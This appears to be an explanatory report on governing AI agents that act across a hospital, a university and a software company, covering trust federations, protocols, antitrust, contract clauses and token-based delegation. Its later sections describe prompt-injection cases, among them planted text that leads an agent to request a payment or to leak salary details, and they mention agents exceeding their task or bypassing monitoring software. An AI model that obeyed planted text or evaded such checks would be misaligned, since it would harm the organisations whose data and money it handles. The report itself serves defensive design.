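eduGAIN lets researchers log in to services at other universities with the account they already have. Universities in each country form an identity federation, and about 80 of these federations belong to eduGAIN. A university deals only with its national federation, which registers it and publishes the technical details that others need to recognise its logins. eduGAIN combines these details from all the federations. The European research network GÉANT operates eduGAIN, and delegates from the federations oversee it and vote on its rules.

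In this chain of trust, a laboratory in Spain accepts a researcher from Japan because her university vouches for her, the Japanese federation vouches for the university, and eduGAIN has admitted the federation. The laboratory chose none of these organisations, but it avoids the worst danger of transitive trust because membership doesn't oblige it to let anyone in. It receives a credible statement of who the researcher is, then applies its own rules about what she may access.

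Federations confirm that a university is real, but they don't normally test how carefully it manages each account. Members can also declare that they follow Sirtfi, a common standard for handling security incidents, but this relies largely on their own word. These checks may be enough for access to a journal, but a hospital would want more before it showed anyone a patient's record.

The parties in the invented project could combine several of these bases. University researchers who review the agent's findings could log in through their federation. The hospital could get warnings about attacks from an industry body. For everything else, the three parties could sign one agreement instead of three separate contracts. This also prevents a gap in responsibility. Under separate contracts, the company and the university might each be able to blame the other if the company's agent leaks the hospital's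 records while running on the university's cluster.

### What a technical standard leaves out

Many new bodies for AI agents write standards, which are easy to mistake for a basis of trust. A prominent example is the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP connects agents to tools and data. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A moved there in August 2026 from the Linux Foundation's wider portfolio. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it, and IBM's competing protocol merged into it in August 2025.

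The foundation provides a venue that no single company controls. In February 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and American Express. More than 150 organisations back A2A, including direct competitors, and the Agentic AI Foundation argues that they would not stay together if one vendor were in control. For a hospital, this removes the risk that a supplier that owned the protocol could change it to suit its own products.

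But a company can follow a protocol perfectly and still copy every record it receives. A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, added digital signatures to "agent cards", in which agents describe what they can do. A valid signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but the description may still be false. The foundation's notice doesn't oblige organisations that use A2A to submit to an inspection or compensate anybody for harm.

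Standards make obligations cheaper to enforce. If all ten members of a group record their agents' actions in the same format, one auditor can check all the records with one set of tools. The group still needs one of the four bases to determine who hires the auditor and what happens to a member that fails.

### Why a pledge is the weakest basis

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) calls it voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* says it is not legally enforceable, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

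The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to keep the models from breaking into other systems. Each is to have an internal team that tests these controls, an outside auditor that assesses them and an independent board committee that receives the results. This is a sensible list, and a hospital could use it as a questionnaire for suppliers. But according to the Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories have no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both report that they had passed after very different tests.

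There is also no stated penalty for a company that quietly stops. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so a supplier's partners would see the findings only if the supplier chose to show them.

Supporters can reply that the pledge is a first step, as Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did when he called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop those standards, which might one day become law. Public promises also give journalists and customers something to hold a company to. All of this may be true, but the hospital has to decide now whether to connect. It can make the pledge more useful by asking the supplier to repeat it in their contract and give the hospital the right to read the auditor's report. If the supplier refuses to promise one customer what it has promised the president, the hospital has reason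 to rely less on the pledge.

A supplier's absence from the list is harder to interpret. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, yet both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. xAI and Nvidia signed, and neither was a Forum member in June.

### When the members are rivals

The hospital, the university and the software company don't compete with one another, so competition law barely affects their project. It matters much more to bodies such as the Forum, because rivals that meet to discuss safety could agree to compete less and present the agreement as a precaution.

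In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, outright and judge most others by their overall effect on competition, an approach known as the rule of reason. A safety motive does not excuse a restraint. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

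Companies have had less official help in applying these rules since December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies began looking for a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC asked for comments on the joint inquiry by 24 April, including on data sharing. In July, the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* noted that no new guidelines had appeared.

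A narrower statement from 2014 covers sharing information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies thought properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as long as firms exchange technical details, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, and not prices, costs or strategic plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. Congress gave it an expiry date, originally September 2025, so anyone planning to rely on it should check that it is still in force. For joint research, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act as only partial.

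| What rivals do together | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| Exchange signs of attacks and defences against them | Low risk if they stick to technical details |
| Test safeguards or do safety research jointly | Usually depends on the effect on competition |
| Agree on when to release models or how fast to develop them | High risk, and the 2014 statement doesn't settle it |

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the riskiest kind of agreement into public debate by calling for slower AI development and "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist,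 Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked for a meeting, but that his department was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI.

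Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another noted that an agency can correct outdated guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. The agencies can also review a specific plan in advance, which seems to suit a new consortium better than a general rule.

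Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Courts may find it persuasive, but a customer can still sue. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. Even a suit that fails costs money to defend, so the argument for a statutory exemption is stronger than its critics allow. But that argument concerns coordinated slowdowns, and two domains can warn each other about planted text without agreeing on when to release a product.

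Members can lower the risk further by defining the collaboration narrowly and making their commercial decisions separately, as Mondaq recommends. Linked agents require extra care because an agent that can read its company's price list might include prices in a message to a rival's agent. Lawyers would not allow that disclosure in a meeting, so the list of forbidden subjects has to cover the agents' outgoing messages too.

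### Whether small firms can get in

Even a consortium that never discusses prices can harm competition by keeping others out. *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps to set a common safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model clears it. The article also cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave members of a security consortium exclusive access to a powerful model for finding flaws in critical software. Outsiders had to wait for protection that members already had. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's waiver on similar grounds, arguing that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology.

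Fixed costs can unintentionally exclude small firms. If members must pay for a $100,000 audit, a company with revenue of $1 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $1 million spends 10%.

One reply is that a small group can begin sooner and share more candidly. The Forum started with its own members, reasoning that they were the ones building the most advanced models and the fixes for them. It has said since February 2026 that it plans to include other developers. The argument for a small group weakens the longer they are left out, because attackers can try the same jailbreak on a company that never received the warning.

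Common standards can also help newcomers. With a protocol such as A2A, a start-up can build one connection instead of a separate one for every large customer. Axios notes that this could make it easier for businesses to switch suppliers, which a cartel would want to prevent.

The terms of entry therefore matter a great deal. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard is normally lawful if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. A consortium that protects patient records can't meet all of these conditions, because its members must comply with the safeguards. It can still publish its entry requirements, charge small members less for audits and let rejected applicants appeal to someone who doesn't compete with them. It can also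 send urgent warnings to non-members, who may be connected to its members in other ways.

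## Writing the terms of the agreement

A single agreement among the invented hospital group, university and software company has to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether someone has broken it. Its drafters can start from *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (Dempsey, Pillitteri and Regenscheid, 2021), which sets out the steps that NIST recommends to US federal agencies and that other organisations may also follow.

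The procedure has four phases: planning an exchange, establishing it, maintaining it and discontinuing it. During planning, a joint team defines the purpose, assesses the risks, identifies the protection the information needs and drafts the agreements. A senior official in each organisation then approves or rejects them. Riskier exchanges need more paperwork. A low-impact file sent by email needs only a log entry. For high-impact information that crosses a direct connection between two systems, Dempsey and colleagues list up to seven documents, including a security agreement for the connection, a memorandum on purpose and money, a non-disclosure agreement and a contract.

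One of the seven is an agreement that each user reads and signs before getting access. An agent cannot usefully sign one because, as Reid and colleagues point out, it doesn't know an organisation's standards of conduct unless someone supplies them, and it faces no real consequences for breaking them. Its home domain therefore has to take on the duties a human user would have accepted personally.

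### Purpose, resources and shared words

The purpose clause comes first because the later clauses depend on it. It stops a partner from finding new uses for what it has received, and it fails when the purpose is as broad as "improving care", which would cover almost anything. The resources come straight from the inventory. Dempsey and colleagues advise sharing only the specific data that the purpose requires, and they note that letting a partner read data in place creates fewer copies than sending it. For the invented project, the clause might read:

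> The company's agent may read the 500 records in Schedule 1, on the university's cluster, to look for missed diagnoses. Nobody may use these records for anything else, including training a model or developing a product. This permission ends on 30 June unless the hospital renews it in writing.

The parties also need to agree on what their words mean. Semantic divergence occurs when two agents use the same term with different meanings. Suppose the company's agent requests a record from the hospital and sets a field called "authorised" to "true". The company uses this to mean that its software has checked the agent's credential, but the hospital uses it to mean that a member of staff has approved the release of that record. The hospital's software checks that the field contains "true" or "false", finds no error and releases a record that nobody has approved, and both organisations log the request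 as successful.

The same thing can happen with a "deadline" of 18:00. The university's scheduler stops the job at that time, while the company's agent treats it as the time to start sending results. The results are lost and neither side reports an error. Reid and colleagues call such failures silent, because each agent acts correctly on its own interpretation. An attacker could also exploit the difference by choosing whichever meaning allows access.

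Dempsey and colleagues anticipated part of the problem in 2021, when they told partners to check whether their databases name things compatibly. With agents, the check matters more because an agent may act on a misreading before any person sees it. A good definition specifies the event that makes a term true and what the recipient must do if it can't tell:

> A request is "authorised" only if a named member of the hospital's staff has approved the release of that record for this study and has not withdrawn the approval. A valid login is not enough. If a request lacks the approver's name or the date of approval, the hospital's system must refuse it and report the refusal to both parties.

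Parties can agree on a definition and still interpret it differently. An easy test is to have each party's engineers write down separately what their system would do with the same ten sample messages, then compare the answers.

### Minimum safeguards, and which rule prevails

One clause lists the safeguards each party will not give up and the minimum it expects from the others. This prevents a partner from saving money at the others' expense. The clause doesn't work if it requires "reasonable security", which nobody can measure, or names a product that will be out of date in a year. "Jobs on the cluster cannot reach the internet" is better because an engineer can test it. Dempsey and colleagues let the organisation that supplies the information specify how it must be protected. They also rate the harm from disclosure, alteration and loss of access separately. A leak of the hospital's records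 would be very harmful, but if the agent couldn't read them for a day, the study would only take longer.

Rules from three organisations will sometimes conflict, and the usual solution is to apply the stricter one. If the hospital allows 500 records and the university's storage policy allows 1,000, the limit is 500. But it isn't always clear which rule is stricter. Suppose the hospital requires everyone to delete text taken from patient records after 30 days, while the company keeps its agent's logs for a year to investigate misbehaviour. A privacy officer would consider the hospital's rule stricter, while a security officer would say the company's is. The parties can satisfy both rules by keeping a log of the agent's actions for a year and deleting any patient text from it after 30 days.

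The "stricter rule" also gives every party a veto. If the university adopted a policy tomorrow that closed its cluster to outside jobs, that policy would be the strictest and the project would stop. New rules should therefore need notice, except in an emergency. A more complete clause divides the decisions by subject:

> Each party must obey every rule that applies, if it can. Otherwise, the hospital's rules govern records, the university's govern the cluster, and the company's govern its model. If a conflict remains, the agent must stop the task until the parties' named officers agree in writing. A new rule takes effect after 30 days, or immediately if it responds to an attack.

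The documents can also conflict. A non-disclosure agreement might forbid the company from mentioning a breach at another customer, while the incident clause requires it to warn the hospital. Dempsey and colleagues recommend getting legal advice on which agreement takes precedence. With three parties and up to seven kinds of document, it is easier to put the order of precedence in the main agreement and make the other documents subject to it.

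### Onward sharing and changes to the agent

The agreement should specify whether the recipient owns the data or only looks after it, whether it may reuse the data or pass it on, and how it must destroy it afterwards. Without these terms, the hospital could vet the company carefully and still lose its records through a supplier it had never heard of.

Agents create new ways for records to reach third parties. If the company sends its agent's logs to an outside monitoring service, any patient text in them goes too. If the agent calls a model on another firm's servers, that firm receives everything in the prompt. The clause should therefore list every permitted recipient, require the same terms from each and make the company responsible for all of them. It should also cover anything the company makes from the records, such as summaries. Otherwise, the company could delete the originals and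 keep a summary of every patient.

The clause on changes prevents a partner from approving one agent and receiving another. Dempsey and colleagues recommend telling partners in writing about planned changes, testing them away from live systems and setting up a joint board to approve any that directly affect the exchange. They were thinking of events such as software upgrades, but an agent's behaviour can also change when somebody edits a sentence in its instructions or a supplier updates the underlying model. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation can't see which models its partners' agents use unless the agreement requires the partners to disclose this.

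If every small edit needs a month's notice, engineers will be tempted to make edits without reporting them. If only "material" changes count, the company decides what is material. It is better to sort changes by type:

> The company must get the hospital's and the university's approval before it gives the agent a new tool or wider access. It must give 14 days' notice of a new model and repeat the agreed tests before using it. It must record any change to the agent's instructions on the same day, in a log that all parties can read. It may make an urgent security repair first, but must report it within 24 hours.

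### Inspection and incident notice

Without a right to inspect, the hospital has only the company's word that it is keeping its promises. Dempsey and colleagues let one party, all the parties or an outside assessor carry out the assessments, provided the parties agree beforehand how thorough the assessments will be and how to respond to the findings. An inspection clause often fails because it grants access to documents but not to the working system. An auditor could confirm that the company has a policy on planted text without finding out whether its agent obeys planted text.

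Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests in which one agent acts as if compromised, because testing agents one at a time can't reliably show how an attack spreads between them. The parties should give the testers written permission, since breaking into another party's system without it may be a crime. The testing clause also needs to set a consequence for failure, such as suspending the agent until it passes.

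An incident clause sets out which incidents partners must report, to whom and with what details, so that no partner keeps quiet while an attack spreads. The reporting deadline should run from when a party first suspects an incident, because a nervous party can put off confirming one. The definition of an incident should include an agent following planted text or going beyond its task, even if no data has left the system.

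### How far an agent can commit its principal

An agent with authority to order cluster time may order too much. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national laws on contracts that involve automated systems, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on it that December. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, but contracting parties can borrow its rules.

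Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom the software's actions are attributed. If they don't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under this default, if the company's agent orders 20,000 hours of cluster time instead of 200, the order is attributed to the company.

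Under an optional article, however, the university couldn't rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it and the university knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. An order for 100 times the usual amount should make the university suspicious, but an order for 260 hours probably wouldn't. UNCITRAL also provides that using an automated system does not in itself excuse anyone from a legal duty, so the hospital couldn't escape privacy law by blaming an agent.

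Deciding what a party "knew" is difficult when software acts on both sides. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led its platform to fill a trading firm's automatic orders at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the firm, B2C2, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because the programs could only do what they were programmed to do, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. This test offers little help with an AI agent, whose programmer may never have considered the decision it made.

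American law already recognises contracts between programs. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. In the European Union, the eIDAS regulation prevents courts from rejecting an electronic signature solely because it is electronic. Neither law settles how much authority an agent has. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, an informal legal overview by the designers of a protocol for agents' contracts, finds no binding law on whether an agent that goes ahead after terms are posted online commits its principal to them.

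A private limit may not protect the company either. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound if its own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent had permission. The company should therefore put the limit in the agreement, where the university can see it:

> The company's agent may order up to 200 hours of cluster time a month. It may not buy anything else, accept new terms or change this agreement. An order above the limit does not bind the company, and the university's system must reject it. The company is responsible for every order within the limit, whether or not it expected the order.

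Lawyers are also drafting standard terms for this purpose. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". It is a working draft for the European Law Institute, which has not adopted it.

How the contract defines "unexpected" can decide who pays. Suppose the contract allows 200 hours, the company privately sets its agent's limit at 50, and the agent orders 150. The order is expected under the contract's limit but unexpected under the company's own settings. The third definition depends on what the parties could reasonably have expected, which they could argue about for months. Using the contract's limit is fairest to the university, which can read the contract but not the company's settings.

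Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also let the parties list the systems they may use. Under one option, a party that uses an unlisted system bears the legal effects and compensates the other party for its losses. This would give the company a good reason not to replace the approved agent with a cheaper one.

### Liability, insurance and disputes

Even when the company is responsible for an action, contracts often cap its liability at a year's fees. If those fees were $200,000 and a breach cost $3 million, about the median loss the Cyentia Institute found, the hospital would bear $2.8 million. A separate, higher cap for breaches of patient data would help, but only if the company can pay. The hospital should ask for proof of insurance each year and check what it covers, since a policy for data breaches may exclude harm from a wrong diagnosis or an order that nobody intended.

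When several parties may be at fault, the hospital could wait years for compensation while the others argue. The agreement can require the agent's home domain to pay first and recover a share from the university later. Reid and colleagues recommend specifying an authoritative reading of disputed terms, because each principal may otherwise claim that its own agent acted correctly. They also suggest naming the arbitrators and the standard of evidence in advance, and allowing parties a period to cancel high-value commitments.

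### What the Legal Context Protocol records

An arbitrator needs to know which terms applied, but agents may leave a poor record. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that helps resolve disputes, introduced the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. The association has an interest in the protocol's success because companies that adopt it can name the association's services in their terms.

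A company that uses the Legal Context Protocol puts a small file at a standard address on its website. *The Standard*, part of a draft from before the launch, requires only one field in the file, a link to the legal terms. Other fields can give the method for resolving disputes, the jurisdiction, a contact and a fingerprint of the terms. The fingerprint is a string of characters calculated from the document, so changing even a comma produces a different one.

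Before an agent commits its principal, it retrieves the terms, calculates their fingerprint and compares it with the one in the offer. If the two fingerprints match and the agent goes ahead, the fingerprint becomes part of the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Either side can later prove which document applied without relying on the other's files. At a higher level of assurance, the buyer's agent also signs the fingerprint, so its principal can't easily deny accepting the terms.

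The buyer can set limits, such as a maximum price, a list of acceptable jurisdictions or a threshold above which a person must approve. The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* describes software that checks these limits before the agent can sign. The software reads the structured fields and ignores the prose of the contract, which protects it from planted instructions. But an agent could then accept a contract whose fields meet every limit even if its prose lets the seller resell its customers' data. The terms can be a PDF, and the protocol doesn't translate their clauses into rules that a machine can apply.

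The Legal Context Protocol proves what the parties agreed but "does not make an agreement enforceable", according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. Courts and arbitrators still have to decide whether the agent had authority, whether its principal really consented and whether consumer law overrides the terms. In its podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the association adds that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes.

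The hospital project could make limited use of this even though its agreement is confidential, because the protocol also allows private terms, with a temporary link and a fingerprint in each offer. The parties could attach the current agreement's fingerprint to every request for data, so that the hospital's system rejects any agent working under an old version. They would have to build this themselves, since the protocol ties fingerprints to payments and most of the project's requests involve no payment. A matching fingerprint also wouldn't show whether the parties understood "authorised" in the same way.

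### Ending the agreement and returning the data

The clause on ending the agreement prevents a partner from keeping access or data after the reason for sharing them has gone. For a planned ending, Dempsey and colleagues recommend that the party that wants to leave send written notice with reasons and a timetable, then wait for an acknowledgement. An uncooperative partner could fail to reply, so the agreement should set a date on which access ends even without an acknowledgement.

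In an emergency, a party may disconnect first and telephone immediately afterwards. The system's owner normally decides whether to disconnect, but written criteria can allow a named deputy to act. An agent may misbehave at night, so the hospital needs a deputy on call. It also needs its partners to promise not to claim damages for a disconnection made in good faith.

The parties must also decide who deletes what. The company could certify that it has destroyed its copies, but the hospital can't fully verify this, which is another reason to let the agent read records in place.

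### Legal speed and machine speed

All of these clauses may take effect too late to stop an agent. An agent that opened one record a second could open two million in just over 23 days, while many commercial contracts give a party 30 days to correct a breach before the other can terminate. Reid and colleagues concede that once data has crossed a boundary, remedies operate "at human or legal speed".

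The objection holds for an agreement that relies only on damages, but a contract can also require the parties to install limits that work at machine speed. If the hospital's system opens only the 500 records in the schedule, the agent can't read the other two million however fast it works. The parties can also delay the few actions that would do the most harm. A cancellation period is usually a legal remedy, but software can also enforce one by holding a large order for 24 hours before it takes effect, which gives a person time to stop it.

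| Clause | Can software enforce it? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and resources | Yes for access, no for purpose | Judge whether a use served the purpose |
| Shared vocabulary | No, it can check only the format | Agree on the meanings and test them |
| Minimum safeguards | Partly, such as blocking the internet | Check matters such as staff training |
| Precedence | Partly, by stopping when rules conflict | Resolve the conflict |
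| Onward sharing | Only while the data stays on systems that the parties control | Find and penalise copying elsewhere |
| Changes to the agent | Yes, if the host can check which version is running | Approve or reject the new version |
| Audit and testing | Partly, by running tests and keeping logs | Interpret the results |
| Incident notice | Partly, through automatic alerts | Report what the alerts missed |
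| Limits on the agent's commitments | Yes | Decide who pays if the limit fails |
| Liability, insurance and disputes | No, it can only preserve evidence | Decide on fault and compensation |
| Ending and return of data | Yes for access, no for copies | Confirm that the copies are gone |

Software can also enforce a rule wrongly. A typing error might change a limit of 500 records to 50 or 5,000. UNCITRAL would let parties write contract terms in computer code, so they need to agree whether the code or the prose prevails. In the hospital project, an agent should obey the software's limit until a person changes it, even if the limit is too low. The written agreement should then determine who pays for the delay or, if the limit was too high, for the harm.

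## Identifying another organisation's agents and limiting their authority

The agreement in the invented hospital project lets the company's agent read 500 records. The hospital's computers must still recognise that agent and hold it to the limit, which they can do with signatures, certificates and tokens. All three were in wide use before AI agents existed.

A public-key signature uses a pair of mathematically related numbers called keys. The agent keeps its private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

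A certificate connects a public key to a name. An issuer, such as the company's security office, confirms that a key belongs to the diagnostic agent, then signs a short document containing the key, the agent's name and an expiry date. The hospital can use the issuer's public key to check every certificate the issuer signs.

An access token sets out what its holder may do. Many tokens work for anyone who obtains them. King and colleagues therefore require an agent to prove that it holds the private key belonging to its credential. If a token is tied to that key, a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

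### One request in six steps

King and colleagues' draft breaks a request from one domain to another into six steps, labelled F1 to F6. The draft has expired, but the steps rely mainly on existing standards. Suppose the company's agent, running on the university's cluster, wants to read record 217. The university blocks internet access, so the agent uses a private line that leads only to the hospital's gateway, which checks, limits and records traffic from other domains.

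**F1: subject token.** The agent sends the gateway a statement of what it wants to do and a "subject token" that the company issued when the job began. The token identifies the agent and its principal, the employee who leads the study. The agent and the gateway also authenticate each other, so that the agent doesn't send its token to an impostor.

**F2: exchange.** The hospital's internal systems don't accept the company's tokens, so the gateway sends the subject token to the hospital's authorisation server to exchange it for one they accept. It can use OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a published standard from the OAuth family, which also lets people give an app limited access to an account without revealing their password. The server checks the company's signature and the hospital's own policy before issuing the new token.

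**F3: narrower token.** The server issues a new token that works only at the hospital's records service and covers only what the task needs.

**F4: request with task context.** The request goes to the records service with the new token and a description of the task. This context includes the principal, every agent in the chain and any limit on further delegation. A signature at each step prevents an agent from removing itself from the chain or inserting someone else.

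In the **status check (F5)**, the gateway and the records service check that nobody has withdrawn the credentials. Despite its number, this step has to happen before the service releases the record, and it makes sense to check the subject token before the exchange too. King and colleagues suggest that high-assurance systems reject the request if the status service is down. The hospital can do this because the study can wait.

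**F6: audit record.** For each request, including those it refuses, the hospital logs the time, the agent, the principal, the chain, the record requested, the decision and the policy behind it. The company keeps its own log under the same task identifier so that investigators can match the two.

The exchange at F2 adds work, but it keeps foreign tokens out of the hospital's internal systems. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, points out that a domain can accept a new issuer without changing the systems behind the exchange. But the domain has to manage the exchange server and a growing set of policies for different partners. The server also becomes an attractive target, because an intruder who controls it can issue tokens for everything behind it.

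### A sample token, and how authority shrinks

Suppose the diagnostic agent has a helper agent that reads scanned letters. The table shows the token the company issues, the token the hospital exchanges it for, and the token the helper receives.

| | Company's subject token | Hospital's token for the agent | Hospital's token for the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | Diagnostic agent 7 | Diagnostic agent 7 | Helper 3, working for diagnostic agent 7 |
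| **Principal** | The study's lead at the company | The same person | The same person |
| **Scope** | Read records 1 to 500 | Read records 201 to 250 | Read records 240 to 250 |
| **Audience** | The hospital's gateway | The hospital's records service | The hospital's records service |
| **Expiry** | 18:00 | 14:30 | 14:30 |
| **Delegations left** | One | One | None |

A token's audience is the system where it can be used. Someone who steals the helper's token can't use it at the hospital's pharmacy, even if the pharmacy trusts the same authorisation server, because the pharmacy isn't the token's audience.

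The helper might have asked for more than this. Suppose it requested permission to read and edit records 240 to 260 until 15:00. The server applies two rules:

New scope = scope already held ∩ scope requested

New expiry = the earlier of the expiry already held and the expiry requested

The symbol ∩ means the part that two sets have in common. The diagnostic agent can't edit records or open any after number 250, so the helper can't either, and its token expires at 14:30. These rules can only preserve or reduce authority, however many agents join the chain. The hospital can apply the same test to the principal. If the study's lead may see only 300 of the 500 records, an agent working for that person should see no more than those 300.

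*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes what can happen without such rules. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text that requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the bank's system accepts the payment. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none. If the read-only limit had been attached to the request, the payment would have failed.

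Returning to the server for every delegation takes time, and the server may be unreachable. A type of token called a macaroon can be delegated without contacting the server. Its holder can add a restriction, such as "only record 245", and pass the token on. Each restriction is used to calculate the token's signature, so a recipient can't remove one without making the token invalid. Organisations already use macaroons in live systems, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found only prototypes, all within single organisations, of tokens that also record the identity of every agent in a chain. The records service must also be able to check each restriction. It can enforce a list of record numbers, but "only for research" would need a person's judgement.

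### What a gateway can and can't see

King and colleagues recommend that a gateway, besides arranging exchanges, limit the rate of requests and watch for unusual patterns. It can translate between domains that use different protocols, provided it preserves the identities and limits attached to each request. It may decrypt messages to look for leaks, but only with the knowledge and consent of the authorities in both domains. If it then signs a message itself, it must keep evidence of the original signature. Otherwise, the recipient would know only that the message came from the gateway.

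A gateway can check what an agent requests, but not why. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case where a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains planted text telling the assistant to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant has permission only to read the calendar, so the system blocks the salary lookup and the email. It can do this without recognising the planted text as an attack, which is a strong argument for narrow permissions.

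If the assistant also had permission to send email, a gateway at the email service would receive a request with a valid token and an outside recipient. The gateway would have no information about what led to the request, so it would have to block every email to outsiders or let this one through. Software running alongside the agent can trace where the instruction came from, but an agent may bypass that software. The company therefore needs a check close to its agent, and the hospital needs its own at the records service.

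*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* estimates that a thorough check, which weighs the task, the chain and the source of each argument, could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, checks on 200 requests would add 20 seconds to a job. That delay hardly matters in a medical study but might matter in an online marketplace.

### Four ways to recognise a partner's issuer

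All these checks work only if the hospital has the genuine public key of the company's issuer. The hospital needs a reliable way to get that key and to find out when it changes.

The simplest way for two organisations to identify each other's agents is to exchange keys directly, as *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* proposes. The paper tested this design by simulating eight organisations and running 14 types of attack against two of them, using five AI models. With the defences on, 84% of attacks were stopped, compared with 43% with them off. Excluding three attack types for which some results were inferred rather than measured, the figures were 80% and 40%.

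Checking agents' identities and issuers raised the overall figure only from 43% to 61%. The rest of the improvement came from checking which model, tools and instructions each agent was running, and from blocking forbidden actions. Prompt injection failed about half the time with or without the defences. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%), and the checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request. The results are encouraging, but the whole simulation ran as one program, so no signature crossed a network. The agents also used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, which affects how many attacks succeed without defences.

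*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* also derives an agent's identifier from its public key. If the company replaced the key, the agent would get a new identifier, and the hospital would have to link the old and new identifiers in its logs. King and colleagues recommend identifiers that stay the same when keys change.

Organisations can also publish their keys for partners to fetch, which makes it easier to replace the keys often. SPIFFE, an open specification for identifying running programs, works this way. A partner can verify the publisher's web address with an ordinary web certificate, or it can use SPIFFE's own certificates. The second option avoids relying on web certificate authorities, but the two sides must first exchange a key by other means so that the partner can fetch later ones safely. Segat also notes that linking to a partner through SPIFFE means trusting its entire domain,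 so the hospital would need further rules to admit the diagnostic agent and refuse the company's other programs.

OpenID Federation adds a hierarchy to published information. Each member publishes a signed description of itself, an intermediary vouches for the member, and a trust anchor that everyone recognises vouches for the intermediary. A member can follow these signatures upwards to check an organisation it has never dealt with. Italy's digital identity wallet and Brazil's open banking scheme use this model. Segat rejects it for agents that meet without prior arrangement, because both sides must already belong to the federation. This requirement is no drawback for a hospital that chooses its partners deliberately.

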